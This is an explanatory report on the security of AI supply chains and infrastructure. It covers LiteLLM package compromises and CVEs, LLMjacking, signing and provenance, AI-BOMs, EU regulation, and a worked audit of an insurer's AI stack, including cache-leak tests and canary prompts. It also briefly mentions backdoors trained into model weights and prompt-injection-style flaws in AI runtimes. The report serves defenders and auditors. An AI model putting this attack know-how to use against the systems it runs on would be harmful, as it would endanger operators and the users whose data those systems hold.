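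The list of safe versions also keeps changing. LiteLLM fixed the three flaws in several older release lines, including versions 1.88.6 and 1.91.5, so operators could get the fixes without a major upgrade. But OffSeq describes a newer flaw, CVE-2026-145672, that lets someone read files without logging in. The record appeared on December 6, 2026, with the maximum severity score of 10, and lists every version before 1.103.10 as affected. According to that record, an operator who had just moved to 1.91.5 would need to upgrade again. On the newer release lines, the fixed versions are 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5.

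A gateway that only the company's own applications can reach is much less exposed to all of these flaws. Operators can put it on a private network, replace the default master key and turn off features they don't use, such as custom guardrails. Employees who work from home will then need a secure connection to that network.

### LLMjacking

Criminals who steal a provider key can sell access to others while the owner pays the bill. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on several cases that Mandiant handled that year.

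The thieves often start with a key or access token that a developer left in a public code repository, or with a stolen login session. They use it to enter the victim's cloud account, look for more credentials and send requests to models. In several cases the victim had never turned on the cloud company's model services, so the thieves turned them on. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some groups now specialise in breaking into accounts and others in reselling the access. The resellers run their own gateways, which combine stolen access from many victims behind a single address.

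*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one reseller of hijacked LLM access charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and shifted nearly $1 million in costs to one victim. The reseller could charge so little only because someone else was paying, since it would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to cover that amount.

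The bills also grow quickly. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a day. At that rate, a company that checks its bill once a week could lose $700,000 before noticing.

Google recommends spending caps, limits for each model, and keys that work only for the models an application needs. The caps have to cover the whole billing account, because one attacker kept creating new service accounts and soon deleting them. A cap can also cause an outage if a thief uses up the day's budget and leaves nothing for the company's own staff. Alerts set well below the cap give someone time to revoke the key before that happens. A company that doesn't use its cloud provider's model services can block them, and should treat any attempt to turn them on as a serious incident.

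Fireworks says its attackers were after this kind of access. If so, they may have taken the licence records and chat transcripts only incidentally, which would mean a company can lose confidential data to thieves who mainly want free computing.

### Renting or self-hosting

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the risk of an inference provider losing its data. But it takes on the provider's work, including installing updates, maintaining firewalls and isolating users from one another.

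| Risk | When renting | When self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of stored data | The provider's systems and suppliers are further places to steal it from | Depends on the company's own security, and on its cloud company if it rents the machines |
| Flaws in the inference server | The provider installs fixes, but customers can rarely check when | The company must install fixes itself, sometimes within hours |
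| Ports open by mistake | Mainly the provider's responsibility | The company's responsibility |
| Other customers | May share caches or GPUs | None, unless the company rents shared hardware |
| Stolen access | A large bill | Slower service for legitimate users |
| Sudden loss of the service | Likely if the provider has to be cut off | Likely if the company has no spare GPUs |

Publicly reported incidents can't show whether renting or self-hosting is safer. A large provider has to notify many customers after a breach, so the news usually gets out, whereas a small company may never notice that a stranger has used its server. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on more than half of the open Ollama servers it examined, which suggests that self-hosting without proper security can be worse than renting. A provider with a full-time security team can also respond at night, when the first attack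 on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy took place.

Self-hosting still involves outside companies, because the model files usually come from a public repository. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the web applications it hosts), but on July 16 it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

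For many companies the best choice is to rent inference and avoid the provider's storage. The thefts from Notion, Uber and Cursor involved stored or shared data, and Fireworks and Cursor say live requests were unaffected. The insurer could send letters to a provider that keeps no logs, and do any training on its own machines or with redacted letters. The case for self-hosting is stronger for its medical files, but only if someone is available to install urgent fixes at weekends.

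Companies that rent hosting also need a way to leave a provider quickly. Notion had to disable Insights, and Cursor moved all its inference away from Fireworks and temporarily turned off some features while it investigated. A gateway makes switching easier because applications don't need new code to use another provider, although a different model may answer differently. The insurer can prepare by revoking the provider's keys in a test environment, seeing which features stop working, and timing the switch to a second provider.

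## Component lists, signatures and proof of origin

When PyPI blocked LiteLLM 1.107.0 in October, every company that used LiteLLM had to find out whether any of its machines had installed that version. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the incident, cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads, including copies fetched by mirrors and automated systems. A company with an up-to-date list of its components could check within minutes.

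### What a component list records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The idea comes from manufacturing, and *TAIBOM* (2025) dates its formal use for software to work by a US government agency in 2018. The list normally gives each component's name, version, supplier and hash, and it records their dependencies on one another. When a new CVE appears, staff can search the lists instead of logging in to each machine.

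An ordinary SBOM for the insurer's own inference server would include vLLM and PyTorch but might leave out the model. An AI-BOM adds models and datasets. The table shows a possible entry for a model that the insurer has adapted to summarise letters, together with the software that serves it.

| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | claims-summariser, 2026-11-03 | Finding servers that still run an older version |
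| Weights | safetensors file and its SHA-256 hash | Checking that the file on disk is the approved one |
| Base model | Llama 3 8B, at a fixed revision | Learning whether a problem in the original affects the adapted model |
| Training data | Redacted claims letters, January to June 2026 | Tracing a wrong answer, or a letter that should not have been included |
| Python files in the repository | None | Confirming that `trust_remote_code` can stay off |
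| Serving software | vLLM 0.30.0, with the hash of its container image | Matching new CVEs |
| Host software | Nvidia Container Toolkit 1.19.1 | Matching flaws that a scan of the image would miss |

Ordinary dependency tools do not record the base model. A developer who recorded it could at least search for it when a warning appeared.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

Most SBOMs use one of two formats. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes their core abilities as comparable and says the choice between them depends mostly on each organisation's priorities.

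| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Linux Foundation | OWASP |
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 5962:2021 | ECMA-424 |
| Original emphasis | Software licences | Security |
| Models and datasets | Separate profiles, since version 3.0 (2024) | A model component type and model card, since version 1.5 (2023) |

The 2021 ISO text is older than SPDX's fields for AI, so a supplier could deliver a file that meets the ISO standard but has no proper place for the base model or training data. Buyers should specify the version as well as the format, and check that their scanner can read that version. Converting a file to the other format later can lose fields that have no exact counterpart.

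### Official guidance in 2026

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its minimum elements for an AI SBOM on May 12. An earlier document from June 2025 had only outlined the main groups of information. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists the seven groups in the new guidance: metadata about the list itself, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The infrastructure group matters for the insurer because it covers physical and virtual machines, where GPU drivers and the container toolkit are easily forgotten. Performance indicators do not help identify vulnerable servers.

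The guidance doesn't replace ordinary SBOMs, which the working group considers equally valid for AI systems. The newest reference for ordinary SBOMs is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US agency published on July 29 with the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies in other countries to update a 2021 version. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner, notes that these elements apply to all software, but AI systems and online services may need more. An operator can therefore use the July document for its packages and the G7 document for its models and data.

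Both documents are guidance. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the G7 elements are voluntary, but a company that records them will already have some of the information that European law requires.

### How complete and accurate the lists are

The largest study of AI-BOMs, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), suggests that generating a valid file is much easier than filling it with useful information. It examined about 97,500 lists generated for models on Hugging Face. The lists had the correct structure and consistently included the fields CycloneDX requires, but they were only moderately complete overall. They covered basic facts about the model comparatively well. The model card was the least complete part and often lacked the intended use, technical limitations and safety risks.

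A generator can only include what the model's publisher wrote down, so these gaps are partly due to incomplete documentation. Some matter more than others, since failing to name the base model can delay a security fix but omitting a statement on environmental impact does not. The study measured whether a field had content and left the quality of that content to future work, so even a list with every field filled in may be wrong.

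Automation works best for facts that another system already stores. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that takes structured information from the systems developers use to train and track models and has a language model write the descriptive parts. In a preliminary test on eight projects, the structured fields were highly accurate, but the written text remained a problem. Eight projects are too few to predict how the tool would perform on others. Operators can reasonably fill in versions and hashes automatically, but someone who knows the model should check the description.

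The software half of the list also has errors, many of which depend on when a tool creates the list. Suppose the insurer's application accepts any LiteLLM version from 1.100 onwards. A list made from the source code can record only that range. A list made from the finished container image would show the exact version, and one made on the running machine would also show anything staff installed later. Lists from images and machines are therefore more useful in an emergency, but the insurer has to regenerate them after every change. It should also keep the old ones. Even if a test server that ran for an hour on October 21 no longer exists, the keys it held may still work.

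Bundled code, such as the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV, is harder to list. According to *TAIBOM*, some generators examine compiled files for embedded metadata and recognisable pieces of text. This can reveal a bundled library but may miss one whose builder removed those traces. Code that developers pasted from another project, as SGLang's developers did from vLLM, usually has no entry in the component list.

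Even an accurate component list doesn't show whether a release has been tampered with. On the morning of the attack, an entry for LiteLLM 1.107.0 with the hash PyPI published would have looked like any other. Detecting a bad release before anyone installs it requires evidence of where the release came from.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key.

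1. The publisher computes a hash of the finished file.
2. The publisher's computer signs the hash with the private key.
3. The publisher releases the file and the signature.
4. The user computes the hash of the downloaded file and checks the signature with the public key.

The publisher computes s = Sign(private key, H(file)), and the user accepts the file only if Verify(public key, H(file), s) is true. If anyone changes a single byte of the file after signing, the hash H(file) changes and the check fails.

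A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but it does not show which source code went into the file, whether the signer looked at it, or whether the signer was an intruder.

The check also depends on getting the right public key. One command in LiteLLM's instructions for checking a container image downloads the key from the project's GitHub repository, at the release's tag. The October intruder had an owner's access to that repository, so images signed with a replacement key could have passed the same check. The intruder didn't need a replacement, because the pipeline signed the malicious images with the real key. After replacing that key, LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint, a short hash, to its incident post. A user who has saved the fingerprint elsewhere can notice if the key changes again.

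Sigstore, an open-source project, lets developers sign releases without storing a private key for years. The release pipeline first gets a token from GitHub that identifies its repository and workflow (the set of automated steps it runs). Sigstore's certificate service checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links this identity to a new key. The pipeline signs the release with that key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Users then check that the release was signed by the expected identity, such as "the release workflow in this repository", rather than by a particular key.

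Maintainers can also use the log to set an alert for any signature made in their name. An alert at 11:39 UTC on October 21 would have reached LiteLLM's staff up to 80 minutes before they learned of the attack. However, it would have had to wake someone, because it was 4:39 a.m. in California.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several weights files, a configuration file and the files that define its tokens. The model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, signs all of them together. It computes a hash for every file, lists the hashes and signs the list, with either Sigstore or a key the publisher already has. The user's copy fails verification if a file is missing or has been changed or added.

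Including the configuration file is important because the Transformers and vLLM flaws described earlier let attackers run code through that file even when the weights were safe. A machine that hashes one gigabyte a second can check Llama 3 8B, which takes up about 16 gigabytes, in 16 seconds. A one-terabyte model would take nearly 17 minutes, which is inconvenient when an operator needs extra servers quickly. The operator can avoid the delay by checking the model once, when it enters an internal store, and protecting the store from changes.

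Signing would stop someone from replacing a popular model on a mirror, but not a publisher from training a backdoor into the weights.

Signatures also have no effect unless someone checks them. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files, from 817 repositories, that used flagged models. None of the patterns included code to verify where the model came from, so such checks are probably not routine. However, some developers may check models elsewhere, for example when they first download them, and people who use flagged models are probably less careful than average.

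### Recording how a package was built

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF standard for build provenance, a signed record of how a package was built and from what source. The record contains the package's hash, the identity of the build system, the instructions it followed and, ideally, every source it used. Users can compare these details with what they expect for that package.

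The standard's build levels describe how hard the record is to fake. At level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service has to create and sign it, so a developer can't write one by hand on a laptop. Level 3 also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so a poisoned tool such as the Trivy scanner couldn't sign a false record.

After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". The October release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, so a user who verified only its origin would have accepted it.

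### The October release as a test

Mozilla.ai's guide *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends Trusted Publishers as the only measure that removes the route of attack entirely, and argues that a compromised developer account then can't publish a malicious package. The recommendation was a reasonable response to the March attack, in which the intruders uploaded files with a stolen publishing token. In October, however, the intruder used stolen accounts to gain control of the approved pipeline.

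The table compares the two cases. For March, it assumes that LiteLLM was already signing its releases and keeping build records, and that the poisoned scanner could not access the signing process.

| Check | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Would have caught it | Missed it |
| Expected pipeline | Would have caught it | Would have missed it |
| Expected source repository | Would have caught it | Would have caught it only if the record named the repository that supplied the code |
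| Comparison with the public source | Would have caught it | Would have caught it |
| Independent rebuild | Would have caught it | Would have caught it, with some false alarms |
| Second approver | No effect, because the upload bypassed the pipeline | Missed it, because the intruder held two engineers' accounts |

Checking the source repository in GitHub's standard build record might not have exposed the intruder's copy of LiteLLM. The release workflow was in the genuine repository but fetched its code from the intruder's "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real name by a hyphen. A program would spot that difference even if a person didn't, but only if the record included the intruder's repository. The standard record names the repository that contains the workflow and may not mention code that a later step downloads. A step within the workflow could record the download, but someone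 who can edit the workflow can also edit that step.

LiteLLM could solve this by having the build service itself fetch the source and record its address. Alternatively, a verifier could accept only releases built by a reviewed version of the workflow. The intruder had to change the release repository, so the repository's latest commit would no longer have matched the approved one. Somebody outside the GitHub organisation would need to keep the list of approved versions, because otherwise the intruder could have used the owner's token to change the list as well.

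In an independent rebuild, someone builds the package from the public source on a separate machine and compares it with the published package. The official source was clean, so the rebuilt package would have lacked the three added files. An exact comparison would also have found harmless differences. Singh compared every file in the published source archive with the public repository and found that, apart from the hidden folder, five files differed from the closest matching version. Four had an extra line naming the project's description file, a line that genuine releases also contain. The fifth contained the attacker's change. LiteLLM also includes compiled code, which can differ between builds of the same source if the compilers or settings differ.

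Comparing the file names in the source archive with those in the packages users installed would have revealed the added files without a rebuild. The archive omitted the malicious folder, but the packages listed all three files. An automatic rule that blocks any release with a new file that runs when Python starts would have caught 1.107.0 immediately, and also 1.82.8 in March. The rule can't replace a full comparison, because an attacker who knew of it could put the code in an existing file. Waiting three days before installation gives someone time to do the full comparison.

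A second approver helps only if approval requires something that a stolen token doesn't provide. LiteLLM's office device met this condition, but only while a GitHub setting enforced its use. The protection would be stronger if the device added its own signature to each release and users rejected any release without it, because no GitHub account could produce that signature. A person would still have to look at what they were signing, and somebody would have to be in the office for every urgent fix.

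### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident that affects a product. They must send national authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for an exploited flaw, and within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

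An incident that puts malicious code into a product counts as severe. LiteLLM's staff learned of the October release shortly before 13:00 UTC on October 21, so if the Act applies to the company, its first warning was due by about the same time the next day. The Act generally covers companies that sell a commercial version of open-source software, but not volunteers who publish code without making money from it. It mostly excludes online services unless a product needs them to work. The insurer's internal assistant is not a product on the market, so these duties don't apply to the insurer.

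From December 11, 2027, the rule on component lists will require manufacturers to have an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. They won't have to publish it, but authorities can ask to see it. This minimum is low for AI software, because a company that sells an application built on an agent framework could list the framework and omit LiteLLM, which the framework installs as a transitive dependency. Customers who want the full list will have to ask for it in their contracts.

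The EU AI Act sets separate cybersecurity duties. Since August 2, 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including tampering with training data or pre-trained components. This requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can confirm the date for their system in the final published text.

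A system that sets health insurance prices is high-risk under the Act, while an assistant that summarises letters is unlikely to be. The provider of a high-risk system must document any third-party models it used and where the training data came from. The Act does not require an AI-BOM by name, but one would supply much of this information.

US federal purchasing rules have become looser. In 2022, the Office of Management and Budget began requiring agencies to obtain signed statements from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. It withdrew that requirement on January 23, 2026, and now lets each agency decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the standard form and write contracts that require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request. For a cloud service, they can ask for a list of the software running in production, which is the list most likely to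 show an outdated inference server.

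## How an AI stack is audited

A security audit is a planned examination of a system that ends in a list of faults, with evidence and a fix for each. For example, a component list may give vLLM 0.30.0 as the version on a server. An auditor logs in to check this, then tries to find out what an attacker could do with the server as it stands.

The insurer from the earlier examples runs vLLM on its own machines behind a LiteLLM gateway. The gateway caches answers in Redis and sends some questions to one external provider. Suppose two auditors start work on Monday, December 7, 2026. The table shows their plan, with invented working times.

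| Stage | What it produces | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope and the threats | A signed list of systems, likely attackers and forbidden tests | 1 |
| Map components, keys and data | An inventory, and a diagram of where each letter goes | 3 |
| Match versions to known flaws | A list of CVEs that may apply | 1 |
| Check settings and ports | A record of who can connect to what | 2 |
| Review code and fuzz it | Faults that have no CVE, with inputs that trigger them | 5 |
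| Test isolation | Evidence of whether one account can get another's data | 2 |
| Check recovery and key replacement | The time it takes to shut out a thief | 1 |
| Retest after fixes | Confirmation that each fault has gone | 1 |

### Scope, threats and the map

The insurer and the auditors agree on four attackers to consider: a stranger on the internet, an employee curious about other people's files, a thief with a stolen key, and someone who publishes a malicious package. They exclude the provider's own machines because the insurer has no right to authorize attacks on them. Tests that might cause a crash will run on a copy of the system.

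To map the stack, the auditors need a checklist that covers more than software. Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) works well because it divides the chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. The auditors follow one claims letter through the system and note every place that stores a copy. They find copies in the application's database, Redis, the gateway's log and a training file that someone uploaded to the provider in the spring and never deleted. They also list every key, who holds it and what it gives access to.

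The map shows a standby inference server that nobody mentioned. The insurer keeps it for busy days, and it still starts from an old container image with vLLM 0.14.0. The component list covered only the main server.

### Known flaws, settings and open ports

Matching versions to CVE records reveals two critical vulnerabilities. The gateway runs LiteLLM 1.105.2, which has CVE-2026-145672, the flaw that lets someone read files without logging in. The standby server has CVE-2026-22778, the flaw in video handling that lets an outsider take over vLLM.

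A version match shows only that the flawed code is probably present, so the auditors test whether anyone can reach it. From an ordinary office computer, they read a harmless test file on a copy of the gateway without logging in. They find no way to get a video to the faulty decoder on the standby server, because its model accepts only text and the server accepts connections only from the gateway.

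They then try every open port from the internet, an office computer and the gateway itself. Only the secure connection for home workers is reachable from the internet. The office computer can reach the gateway, as it should, but it can also reach Redis, which only the gateway needs to access. The Redis password is in a setup guide that all staff can read.

### Code review and fuzzing

Two auditors can't review all of vLLM in five days, so they read the application, a converter that extracts text from letters, and the gateway's configuration. The insurer's own developers wrote these, and nobody outside the company has examined them. The auditors concentrate on places where text, files or web addresses from outsiders enter the program.

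Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones make it fail. The fuzzer starts with valid files, changes parts of them, and keeps any altered file that causes the program to run code it hadn't run before. It then alters those files further to reach deeper into the program. At 200 files a second, it can try about 17 million in a day. For the insurer, the fuzzer finds a damaged PDF that crashes the converter.

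Fuzzing works best on decoders and file parsers, where a mistake usually causes a crash. It is nearly useless for finding a cache that gives one employee's answer to another, because nothing crashes and the answer looks normal.

### Testing with two accounts

To look for that kind of fault, the auditors create one account with a claims handler's rights and another with a marketing employee's. They plant a fake medical file that contains a nonsense phrase and that only the claims account may open.

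1. The claims account asks about the injuries in the file and gets an answer containing the phrase.
2. The marketing account asks the same question and gets the same answer.
3. The auditors empty the semantic cache, and the marketing account asks again. This time the assistant refuses, because the account has no right to open the file.

The last step rules out a mistake in the file's permissions. The auditors repeat the test with 50 reworded questions, refilling the cache each time, and the phrase reaches the marketing account for 41 of them.

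A clean result would have been harder to interpret. If the chance of a leak on each try is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

so 50 tries without a leak would still be compatible with a leak in about 6% of cases. The tries also have to be independent, and 50 questions about one file on one quiet afternoon are not.

The auditors also check the rented provider's prompt cache, using the cached-token counts that Sun and colleagues used to test gateways. When the marketing account sends a long prompt that only the claims account had sent before, the provider reports cached tokens. The two departments share a provider key, so they also share a cache.

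### Replacing a stolen key

The auditors now ask the insurer's staff to act as if someone had stolen the provider key. Staff create a new key, put it in the gateway and revoke the old one. The auditors then send a request with the old key. The request should fail. This check takes a minute and would have shown LiteLLM's staff that their leaked master key still worked.

In this exercise the old key keeps working for three hours and 40 minutes, because only one employee can log in to the provider's website and she is travelling. When she revokes it, a nightly reporting program stops working because someone had copied the key into it years earlier, bypassing the gateway.

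Cleaning up after a real attack involves much more than replacing one key. Dholakia and Jaff report that after the March attack, LiteLLM's team replaced its PyPI, GitHub and Docker credentials and its maintainers' accounts, and removed about 6,000 open branches that an intruder might have misused. An audit can't rehearse all of that in a day, so it makes sense to choose the key whose theft would do the most damage.

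### The findings, in order of urgency

| Order | Finding | Severity | Evidence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone in the office can read the gateway's files | Critical (10) | Auditors read a test file without logging in | Upgrade LiteLLM to 1.105.6 today |
| 2 | Office computers can use Redis | High | Auditors logged in from a marketing computer | Firewall rule and new password today |
| 3 | Saved answers reach people who may not see the source | Medium (6.5) | Planted phrase leaked in 41 of 50 tries | Turn the semantic cache off today; add access rights to its key |
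| 4 | A revoked key would take hours to stop working | Medium | 3 hours 40 minutes in the exercise | Give two more people access; remove the copied key |
| 5 | Old claims letters remain with the provider | Medium | The spring training file is still in its storage | Delete the file; set a 30-day limit |
| 6 | Standby server runs vLLM 0.14.0 | Critical (9.8) | Version confirmed; no route found to the video decoder | Rebuild the image this month; load no video model before then |
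| 7 | Departments share the provider's prompt cache | Low | Cached tokens reported across accounts | Separate workspace for claims |
| 8 | A damaged PDF stops the letter converter | Low | The saved file crashes it every time | Repair the converter; restart it automatically |

The cache fault gets a CVSS score of 6.5 because the person who exploits it needs an account and can only read data. The score for the video flaw assumes that anyone on the internet can take over the machine. Neither score takes account of how the insurer has set up its system. A rough estimate of the harm does:

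expected harm ≈ events per day × days until the fix × harm per event

Suppose staff ask 2,000 questions a day, the semantic cache answers 15% of them, and 2% of those answers come from a file the person asking isn't allowed to open. That is six disclosures a day, or 180 if the insurer waits a month, and none of them requires an attacker. The video flaw causes no incidents as long as the server can't receive video.

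However, the figure of zero is only as reliable as the auditors' reasoning. They may have missed a route, and a developer could load a video model on the standby server next week without knowing that the server's safety depended on the old model. The finding therefore has a deadline and a written condition. Dropping it from the list would be a mistake, especially since rebuilding an image takes little work.

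### Retesting after the fixes

In January the auditors repeat the tests that failed. They refill the semantic cache with queries from the claims account before sending any from the marketing account. Otherwise, if the insurer had only emptied the cache, the marketing account would get no saved answers and the fault would appear to be gone. The auditors also confirm that colleagues within the claims department still get saved answers, because a fix that eliminates the cache's savings is likely to be switched off.

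Flaws may remain unfixed after they are found. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, by the security company Cyera, reports ten flaws in llama.cpp. Cyera could not complete the disclosure process with the project's maintainers, so VulnCheck assigned the CVE numbers. When Cyera checked a new build on June 1, 2026, five flaws were still there, including two in the server that scored 8.1 under one version of CVSS and 9.2 under another. Cyera published its own patches for these five. An operator who applies them has to maintain a private version of llama.cpp until the official one includes fixes.

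### What published audits found

Audits of open-source AI software are often public, so an operator can read what experts found in a component before adopting it. The security company Trail of Bits audited safetensors, the model format that stores only numbers. According to the company's *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), two consultants worked on the audit from March 20 to 24, 2023, with full access to the source code. A week is reasonable for a small, single-purpose library, but would barely be enough to understand a program the size of vLLM.

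Trail of Bits' audit of Gradio, a library for building web pages where people can try out a model, took four weeks. Its report, *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024), lists 27 findings, eight of them high severity. Several were ordinary web faults. One let an uploaded file run a script in another visitor's browser, and another let outsiders make the server contact internal addresses. According to Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5*, the team fixed all the issues before releasing version 5. By then, Hugging Face hosted more than 470,000 Gradio apps, and those built on earlier versions needed an upgrade to get the fixes.

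The auditors found that Gradio's build pipeline used outside tools without pinning their versions, and that secrets were stored in a code repository. They rated both findings "low". LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026 began with similar weaknesses, an unpinned scanner and a key in a public repository. The low ratings may have been right for Gradio, since the harm depends on what else the pipeline can reach. But an operator who reads only the high-severity findings in an audit would miss these weaknesses.

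OSTIF, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, arranges audits for projects that couldn't easily pay for one. In January and February 2026 it had Trail of Bits examine ExecuTorch, the part of PyTorch that runs models on phones and other small devices. The auditors read and fuzzed the code that loads model files, reported 42 findings, and later checked the fixes. Eight findings were of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined. Most concerned missing checks on input data, the area the auditors had been asked to examine. The auditors recommended a review of the whole component.

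The number of findings is a poor basis for comparing products because it depends on how long the auditors worked, how much code they covered and how they divided one fault into several entries. ExecuTorch had more findings than Gradio, but that does not show it is less safe.

A much broader and shallower audit covered 25 popular AI projects in late 2024 and early 2025, among them Ollama, llama.cpp, Ray and Transformers. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security company Ada Logics, spent only four hours reading each project's code. They found ten vulnerabilities specific to language models, including cases where the program could mistake a user's text for a system instruction. Their survey of working practices is more useful to an operator choosing components.

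| Practice | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Had dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
| Had 100 or more vulnerable dependencies | 5 |
| Used a tool that proposes dependency updates | 11 |
| Ran no automated security check on source code | 19 |
| Published no policy for reporting flaws | 16 |
| Consistently had two maintainers approve each change | 0 |
| Checked signatures, hashes or origin of outside data | 0 |

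In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code, which users would be unlikely to deploy unchanged. Twelve projects had no CVEs from the previous two years, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had done security research on them, so the lack of CVEs probably meant that nobody had looked for vulnerabilities. In one project written in a language prone to memory errors, the auditors set up continuous fuzzing, which has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

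vLLM and LiteLLM were not among the 25. OSTIF's founder, Derek_OSTIF, in *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, offered vLLM's developers a free review on their forum. One of them welcomed it, but replied that what the project needed most was people to help fix the issues it already had. OSTIF offered to help with those as well.

### Contests and AI tools

Pwn2Own is a contest that pays researchers for breaking into fully updated products with previously unreported flaws. The Berlin contest in May 2025 was the first with an AI category, and seven of the 28 new flaws that contestants demonstrated were in AI products. Wiz's researchers exploited a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that was later catalogued as CVE-2025-23266. They also broke into Redis through a flaw in its scripting feature, which Redis's developers publicly fixed that October. Until then, an auditor who matched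 Redis versions to CVE records would have missed this flaw.

A hacking contest can show that a skilled team can break a product, but it provides little evidence about products nobody attacked. Contestants choose targets partly by the prize, and they stop when they have one working attack, whereas an audit is supposed to continue after finding one.

AI tools now do some of the reading in an audit, and two rates help to judge them. The first is the share of a tool's reports that are real flaws. If a tool reports 200 flaws and 30 are real, that share is 15%, and auditors who need half an hour to dismiss each of the other 170 spend 85 hours on them. The second is the share of real flaws that the tool finds. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, but auditors can run the tool on an old release whose flaws have since become public and count how many it reports. Those flaws must have become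 public after the model was trained, because otherwise it may have memorized them. For a project like vLLM, a tool that produces many reports and no fixes could make matters worse.

### Planting bait at a provider

The insurer can't send auditors into its provider's data centre, but it can test some of the provider's promises from outside. The cache tests by Gu and colleagues and by Fahey worked this way. The insurer can also put a canary, a fake secret with no legitimate use, in a prompt. If anyone uses the secret, someone has read that prompt.

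Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that researchers at the security company Dragos put canaries in about two million prompts to AI services and found breaches at three providers. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, writes that between July and November 2026, each prompt carried its own web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Because every canary was different, the researchers could tell which prompt a thief had read.

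None of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers copied every prompt that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, then began testing some of the stolen keys within hours. Some of the prompts stolen from the other two providers included a request for zero data retention, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). That setting doesn't stop an intruder from copying a prompt while the provider processes it.

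Dragos also found leaks that did not require a break-in. In one marketplace, requests go to whichever reseller charges least, and a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep them. The resellers the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried the planted logins by hand.

An attempt to use a stolen key is stronger evidence than a visit to a link, which may come from an automatic safety check. Someone who tries a key has clearly read the prompt for their own purposes. One Chinese laboratory's systems opened links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Large American providers sometimes opened links as well. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, explained on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests, stored them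 in logs and opened some. It said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. Storing part of a prompt in a log is still hard to reconcile with zero retention, whatever the reason.

### What OpenRouter did

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on November 22, says the gateway company removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. According to the notice, these endpoints lost only their eligibility for requests that demand zero retention. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Cybersecurity Monday* that OpenRouter had "delisted" the 125, which suggests, contrary to the notice, that customers could no longer use them.

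Dragos had flagged some of the providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution, so the 125 endpoints did not necessarily all break their promises. OpenRouter didn't name the three providers it dropped, but linked to notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns some of the prompts customers sent in June and July. OpenRouter says that the findings showed no breach of its own systems, that it has informed all potentially affected customers, and that endpoints must pass a check before they regain the label. It is also adapting Dragos' method to run such tests continuously.

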